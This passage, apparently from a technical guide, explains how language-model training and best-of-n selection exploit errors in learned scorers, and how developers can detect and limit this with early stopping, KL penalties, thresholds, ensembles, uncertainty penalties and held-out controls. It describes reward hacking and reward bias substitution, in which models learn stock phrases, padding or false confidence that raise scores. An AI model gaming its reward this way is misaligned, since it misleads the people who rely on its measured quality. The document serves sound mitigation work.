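### Reading the results together

In the table below, "up" means a rise larger than the usual variation between runs, and "outcome" means a checkable result or a blind human comparison.

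| Score | Control scorer | Outcome | Most likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up, and by more than with shuffled rewards | The reward produced a real gain | Report the gain in outcome, not the gain in score |
| Up | Up | Up, but equally with shuffled rewards | Training helped, or the model recalled test answers | Test on new problems and don't credit the reward |
| Up | Up, but less | Up, but less than the score implied | A mixture of real gain and scorer error | Report the gain in outcome and look for the exploited feature |
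| Up | Up | Flat | The scorers share an error, or the outcome test is too small | Read the outputs and enlarge the test |
| Up | Flat or down | Up | The control scorer misses a real improvement | Trust the outcome and replace the control |
| Up | Flat or down | Flat | The gain is scorer error | Reject the gain |
| Up | Up, flat or down | Down | Optimisation has made the outputs worse | Stop and go back to an earlier version |
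| Flat | Up, flat or down | Up | The score misses a real improvement | Stop using the score to choose between versions |

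## Limiting how far the optimiser can fit the noise

If these checks show that much of a gain comes from scorer error, the developer can go back to an earlier version, but a second run with the same set-up will probably exploit the same errors. To prevent this, the developer can restrain the optimiser, change how the score becomes a reward, or improve the scorer.

### Stopping early and staying close to the start

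The easiest remedy is to stop training sooner. The developer scores saved versions of the model with a control scorer and keeps the version at which the control score levels off. Small dips in the control score may be due to chance. For example, if the control scores of 200 outputs have a standard deviation of 1, their average has a standard error of 1/√200 ≈ 0.07, which is larger than a dip of 0.05. Using the same prompts for every version makes the comparison more precise.

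Stopping early doesn't remove error that the model has already exploited. When Yan and colleagues trained on BLEURT for English to German, the run collapsed. Before the collapse, BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose while BLEU and BERTScore fell. A developer who used COMET as the control would therefore have continued training when BLEU would have led them to stop.

A second remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

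reward = R(y) − β log(p_now(y) / p_start(y))

Averaged over the model's outputs, the penalty is β times the KL divergence. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for where such training leads if it runs to its optimum. Each output ends up with a probability proportional to

p_start(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

For a cosine reward between 0 and 1, training can therefore multiply an output's probability by at most exp(1/β). With β = 0.02, that is about 5 × 10²¹, so a bizarre string with a starting probability of 10⁻³⁰ remains practically impossible. But if one answer in a thousand ends in a stock phrase that raises the cosine by 0.2, the odds of that phrase grow by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and it ends up in 96 percent of answers. The penalty is much better at blocking strange strings than phrases the model already uses occasionally. Its strength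 also depends on the scale of the reward, because multiplying the reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter language model against small reward models and used a 7-billion-parameter reward model to define true quality. With a quarter of the training labels deliberately wrong, a strong penalty (β = 0.2) stopped true quality from falling late in the run, but the final quality was much lower than with the best methods they tried. The penalty discourages every move away from the starting model, including moves that improve the outputs, and Eisenstein and colleagues point out that it doesn't correct the scorer's errors.

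Yan and colleagues tried a third remedy, which mixes imitation of the references into the training loss:

L = λ L_metric + (1 − λ) L_reference

L_metric is low when the model's translations score well on BLEURT, and L_reference is low when the model gives the reference translation a high probability, word by word. A model that outputs a sentence about a hotel for every input gives most references a very low probability, so L_reference rises steeply. With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose. The rise was smaller than at the early peak of the BLEURT-only run, but the other metrics had fallen at that peak.

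The team compared the weights using these same metrics, so the metrics are no longer fully independent evidence for the chosen weights. The method also needs good references, and a developer who has them should check whether the reward improves on imitation alone. In the Tibetan experiments, imitation alone produced a higher cosine similarity than the cosine reward did.

### Rewarding less of the score

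A graded reward increases with every rise in cosine, including rises that come from error. With a threshold, raising the cosine of an output that already passes does not increase its reward. The quality of the reward then depends on how many bad outputs pass (false positives) and how many good ones fail (false negatives).

Huang and colleagues compared the damage from these two errors in their game experiments. They started with a perfect reward function, which gave the agent a reward for every subgoal it reached. In one version, they removed the rewards for a percentage of the subgoals. In the other, they kept those rewards and added one-off rewards of 0.1 at places covering a percentage of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more than the missing rewards did. An agent may still find the next subgoal after a missing reward, but a false reward draws it to the wrong place.

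The experiment doesn't show how many false negatives are worth accepting to avoid one false positive, because a percentage of the subgoals and the same percentage of the map aren't equal amounts of error. The team also concedes that its tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives because they have long sequences of steps and few rewards.

Their own reward, BiMI, pays at most once for each instruction:

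reward = max(A − f, 0)

The term A is 1 if the cosine reaches a threshold q and 0 otherwise. The term f is the share of time steps in the previous training round at which the scorer accepted the instruction. If it accepted "climb the ladder" at 30 percent of steps, the reward for a success is only 0.7. A scorer that accepts an instruction so often is probably wrong much of the time.

A developer sets the threshold q by scoring examples of correct behaviour. If they can tolerate 10 percent of correct behaviour falling below q, they score 100 examples and set q near the tenth-lowest cosine. This limits false negatives but not false positives, whose number depends on the encoder. In Frias's audit, damaged instructions scored as high as faithful rewrites, so a threshold would not have separated them.

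The table shows results for agents whose cosine reward used single video frames. The novelty bonus rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. Minigrid is a navigation game. All the agents also received the game's own reward.

| Additional reward | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Graded cosine | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
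| Cosine with threshold | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |
| BiMI | 0.162 | 37.5 | 8.0 |
| BiMI and novelty bonus | 0.267 | 57.7 | 11.0 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise BiMI's improvement over the graded cosine, and in Minigrid that improvement was large. But an agent can also be trained with the novelty bonus alone. Adding BiMI to that bonus helped a lot in Montezuma's Revenge and hardly at all in Minigrid, and it nearly halved the score in Crafter. The term f lowered the Crafter score, perhaps because it also devalues actions that an agent has good reason to repeat.

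A threshold can also be too strict. Plashchinsky's small models learned almost nothing from a reward for exactly correct answers, because they rarely produced any. A developer should therefore check that the starting model passes the threshold at least occasionally.

### Penalising unfamiliar outputs

Scorers tend to make larger errors on outputs unlike their training data, so another remedy is to lower the scores of such outputs. Yu and colleagues call their version "caution". A small network learns to predict the activations in one hidden layer of the reward model, using ordinary answers from the starting model. It predicts less accurately on unfamiliar answers, so its error can serve as a penalty:

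cautious score = S(y) − λ |P(y) − T(y)|²

Here T(y) is the actual vector of activations and P(y) is the prediction. Best-of-n then keeps the answer with the highest cautious score. In one example, the reward model alone ranked a long, wrong answer to a problem about laundry first out of 1,000. Adding the penalty moved it to 996th.

The team trained the predictor on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and also tested it on harder tasks. The table shows the accuracy with 512 answers per question.

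| Basis for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three sets, but on the two harder ones it worked better without the reward model. A developer should replace a scorer this poor rather than add a penalty to it. On BIG-Bench Hard, even with the penalty and the reward model combined, accuracy fell from its peak of 18.5 percent as the number of answers grew.

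The predictor can be too good. A larger network roughly halved the prediction error, but final accuracy fell from 82.2 to 80.2 percent. The team thinks accuracy fell because the larger network also predicted unfamiliar answers well, so the penalty no longer distinguished them from familiar ones.

Yu and colleagues consider their penalty less restrictive than a limit on the overall distance from the starting model, because such a limit restricts all unusual answers alike. Their penalty still lowers the score of a good answer in an unusual style, and it misses exploits that are already common in the starting model's outputs. An embedding model also has hidden layers, so the method should work there too, but Yu and colleagues tested it only on reward models.

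Drug designers have tried a related approach. In *Confidence is the key* (2026), van Weesep, Chankeshwara and colleagues trained a generator to design ring-shaped peptides that can pass through cell membranes. A classifier estimated the probability that each peptide was permeable. Over 350 training steps, the average probability rose from 0.51 to 0.87, but the number of confident predictions rose much less.

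To measure confidence, they used conformal prediction, which compares a new prediction with predictions for known examples. P1 measures how well a peptide fits in with known permeable peptides, and P0 measures how well it fits in with non-permeable ones. They counted a prediction as confident if P1 was above 0.2 and P0 was below 0.2. During the ordinary run, P1 rose from 0.15 to 0.23 and P0 fell from 0.35 to 0.23, so an average peptide at the end still fitted both groups.

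They then made the reward depend on prediction confidence. Maximising P1 or minimising P0 alone worked worse than using the raw probability. The best version gave the full reward for confident predictions and smaller rewards for the rest. After about 150 steps, half of the valid peptides generated with it had confident predictions. However, it did not produce significantly more confident hits in total than the raw probability did.

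Conformal prediction guarantees its error rate only if new examples come from the same distribution as the known ones. An optimiser changes the distribution, so the guarantee can fail during optimisation, when a developer needs it. The success measure in this study was also part of the reward, and the team reports no laboratory test of whether the peptides with confident predictions were more permeable.

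### Combining several scorers

If scorers make different errors, an output that exploits one of them should get lower scores from the others. Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining k scorers:

mean = (S₁ + … + S_k) / k

worst case = the lowest of S₁, …, S_k

uncertainty-weighted = mean − λ × variance of S₁, …, S_k

Suppose three scorers give output A 0.95, 0.60 and 0.55, and output B 0.68, 0.69 and 0.70. A has the higher mean (0.70 against 0.69), but B has the higher worst-case score (0.68 against 0.55). B also has the higher uncertainty-weighted score, which is the mean minus λ times the variance. With λ = 0.5, A's variance of 0.032 lowers its score to 0.684, while B's stays at about 0.690. Before combining encoders, a developer has to put their cosines on one scale, or the encoder with the widest spread will dominate the result.

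Coste and colleagues used five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 answers, combining the models' scores raised final quality by about 30 percent over a single model, and by about 75 percent when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With the wrong labels, quality eventually fell when the scores were averaged, but not when they were combined with the other two formulas. In reinforcement learning, those two formulas reduced the decline without eliminating it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 stopped the decline without noticeably reducing quality, whereas stopping it with a single model had taken a penalty 20 times as strong.

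Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human labels. On a summarisation task, a larger reward model scored summaries selected with a single reward model above the starting model's in 85.3 percent of cases. Selecting with five reward models fine-tuned from one base raised this to 87.3 percent, and using five with separately pretrained bases raised it to 90 percent. But training against the separately pretrained models doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text copied from the source. In another task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. All five models gave higher scores for these changes, so combining the models didn't prevent them.

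The labels may explain part of the difference between the two studies. In one, human raters slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and every reward model could learn this preference from the same data. In the other, Coste and colleagues took their labels from another reward model, which also defined true quality, so a bias in the labels would not have counted as an error.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, training approaches the result of optimising the scorers' average, including any bias they share. The best-of-100 example shows how much this matters. If each of k scorers has error variance 0.25 and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the average has error variance

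0.25 × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

| Scorers | Correlation of errors | Gain in true quality | Gain in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.24 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0 | 2.45 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.32 | 0.39 |
| Very many | 0.6 | 2.34 | 0.35 |

At a correlation of 0.6, five scorers remove less than a third of the exploited error, and adding more hardly helps. Adding one different scorer therefore helps more than adding several similar ones. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces the computation needed by putting three scoring layers on one shared network, which also reduced the decline in quality. Errors that arise in the shared network would still affect all three scores.

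Yan and colleagues found that training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5 percent and kept the word-based metrics stable, which training on COMET alone had not done. The entropy of the translations also returned to the level of the references. However, a scorer that is added to the reward can no longer serve as a control. COMET was part of the reward and UniTE shares COMET's base model, so their gains are weak evidence of better translations.

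### Repairing or updating the scorer

The most direct repair is to add the exploits found in an audit to the scorer's training data as examples of bad outputs. This may fix the known exploits, but as Yu and colleagues argue, nobody can list every possible exploit. Yan and colleagues recommend balancing the training data so that common material, such as hotel reviews, doesn't dominate, but they didn't test this.

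A separate filter can reject suspicious inputs before they reach the scorer. Freiberger and colleagues trained an image classifier on 60,000 pictures, half of them made to fool CLIP, and it classified 99 percent of new test pictures correctly. All the fooling images came from one search method, so the result is weak evidence that the filter would catch images from another. If the filter becomes part of a reward, the optimiser can also learn to get past it.

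For scorers that compare images with texts, a developer can also narrow the modality gap, as Freiberger and colleagues did. With Δ as the average image vector minus the average text vector, the shift is

new image vector = image vector − λΔ

new text vector = text vector + λΔ

They chose λ = 0.25 to preserve as much of CLIP's ordinary accuracy as possible. The shift worked against the old fooling images but not against new ones made for the shifted model, so a developer has to repeat the attack with new images after every repair.

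The scorer can also change during training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes R2M, which gives the reward model access to the language model's hidden activations. After each training step, R2M updates only a small attention module and the final scoring layer. It needs no new human labels because it trains the reward model to prefer the highest-scoring answer to each prompt over the lowest-scoring one.

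An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with R2M had a length-adjusted win rate of 34.5 percent on the AlpacaEval benchmark, compared with 28.4 percent after the same training with a frozen reward model. On summarisation, the win rate rose from 75.3 to 81.6 percent. The reward model's accuracy on held-out human preferences rose from 72.3 percent to 77.4 percent in one run and to 78.6 percent in another, so the updates did more than adapt it to the language model.

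The labels are a weak point of this method because, if an exploit earns the highest score, the update trains the reward model to score it even higher. In a comparison run that updated only the scoring layer, without the language model's activations, the summarisation win rate fell from 75.3 to 66.9 percent. Human labels for a sample of current outputs would avoid training the reward model on its own scores, but they cost more.

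A changing scorer also makes the reward curve harder to interpret. R2M gave higher rewards than the frozen model, so a rise could come from better outputs or from the scorer giving the same outputs higher rewards. A developer who updates the scorer should keep a frozen copy and use it to re-score outputs from the whole run.

### When one fix creates another problem

Removing one exploit doesn't remove the incentive to find others. Lamparth and colleagues call the result reward bias substitution. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for length:

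reward = R(y) − λ × (number of tokens)/100

The experiment used length penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs each. As λ rose from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. But on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options, accuracy fell from 56 to 41 percent, while the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the change.

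According to the team, a length penalty discourages cautious qualifications, so the optimiser gains from sounding confident. The experiment doesn't show that the extra confidence caused the loss of accuracy, since shorter answers may have left less room to work out the facts. Either way, a developer who measured only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success.

Re-scoring a fixed set of outputs can't rule out this problem. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful fix, a substitution and an overcorrection can all give identical results on such a set, even if the developer knows the true quality of every output in it. This can happen because the optimised outputs also depend on the starting model, which may favour outputs that the fixed set hardly covers.

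One study examined a published correction for length bias. Over a whole benchmark, the correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. Among answers to the same prompt, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and for three of these the new bias was stronger than the old one. The study also surveyed 30 published works on such fixes, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had been removed rather than shifted.

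They recommend testing every fix with best-of-n or a short training run, from at least two different starting models. The test should measure true quality, length, confidence and flattery, regardless of which one the fix targets. For the Tibetan translation model, whose developers added a check against mixed languages, this would mean looking for other behaviours that raise the cosine without changing the language. These tests can detect substitutions only in the features they measure, so people still need to read the outputs.

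### How a control scorer wears out

Many of these remedies use a control scorer to decide when to stop, which penalty to use or which version to keep. Each decision makes the control part of the optimisation. Suppose 20 saved versions are equally good and their average control scores differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The highest-scoring version will, on average, look better than it is by m(20) × 0.07 = 1.87 × 0.07 = 0.13.

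*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduces Thresholdout, a method for limiting overfitting to held-out data, which researchers often reuse to tune settings or decide when to stop. The developer never sees the held-out items. Instead, the developer submits a measure, such as a model's average score, and a program computes it on both the training items and the held-out items. If the two averages are close, the program reports only that they agree. If they differ, it returns the held-out average with random noise added.

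Because most replies reveal so little, the number of questions the developer can ask grows exponentially with the number of held-out items. After the averages have disagreed a set number of times, the program stops answering and the developer needs new items. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) covers the harder case where every question gets a numerical answer. The number of items its efficient method needs grows with the square root of the number of questions, so a hundred times as many questions require ten times as many items.

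A simpler version by Dwork and colleagues gives only yes-or-no answers. Ten answers have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so they can lead to at most 1,024 different final models. If a fixed model has a one-in-a-million chance of a misleading held-out result, the final model's chance is at most about one in a thousand.

By the same reasoning, a single early-stopping rule does little harm. If the developer checks only whether the control score has fallen at each of 50 checkpoints, and stops the first time it has, there are just 51 possible outcomes. The control becomes unreliable much faster if the developer repeats the run with new settings and compares the exact control scores each time. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) suggests exploring freely on one set of data and using a protected set only to confirm findings before publication.

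These methods prevent overfitting to the items but not to the control scorer, whose fixed errors affect old and new items alike. A developer who uses the control to choose among 20 versions with different habits will tend to pick one whose habits the control scores too highly, even with a million held-out prompts. To detect this, the developer needs human judgements or a second control with different errors, kept unused until the end.

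### An order of work for a limited budget

None of these studies compared all the remedies on one task with an embedding model as the scorer. The order below starts with the steps that take the least effort and puts changes that require a new audit near the end.

1. Before the run, set aside one control scorer and a few hundred prompts for the final evaluation. Choose a different control for stopping.
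2. Block the exploits that the audit found with simple rules, such as a language check, and attack the scorer again.
3. For best-of-n, reduce the number of drafts. For training, add a small KL penalty, and mix in a likelihood loss if good references exist.
4. If damaged outputs mostly score below good ones, replace the graded cosine with a threshold that the starting model sometimes reaches.
5. Do a short run and read the highest-scoring outputs. Compare their length, confidence and variety with the starting model's, including features that the remedies didn't target.
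6. If the outputs still exploit the scorer, add a second scorer with a different base model and training data to the reward. For best-of-n with many drafts, a penalty on unfamiliar outputs is an alternative.
7. Retrain or update the scorer only if these steps fail, then repeat the audit.
8. Use the reserved control and prompts once, together with a direct test of the task. If they show no gain, spend what is left on better references or human labels before trying another run.
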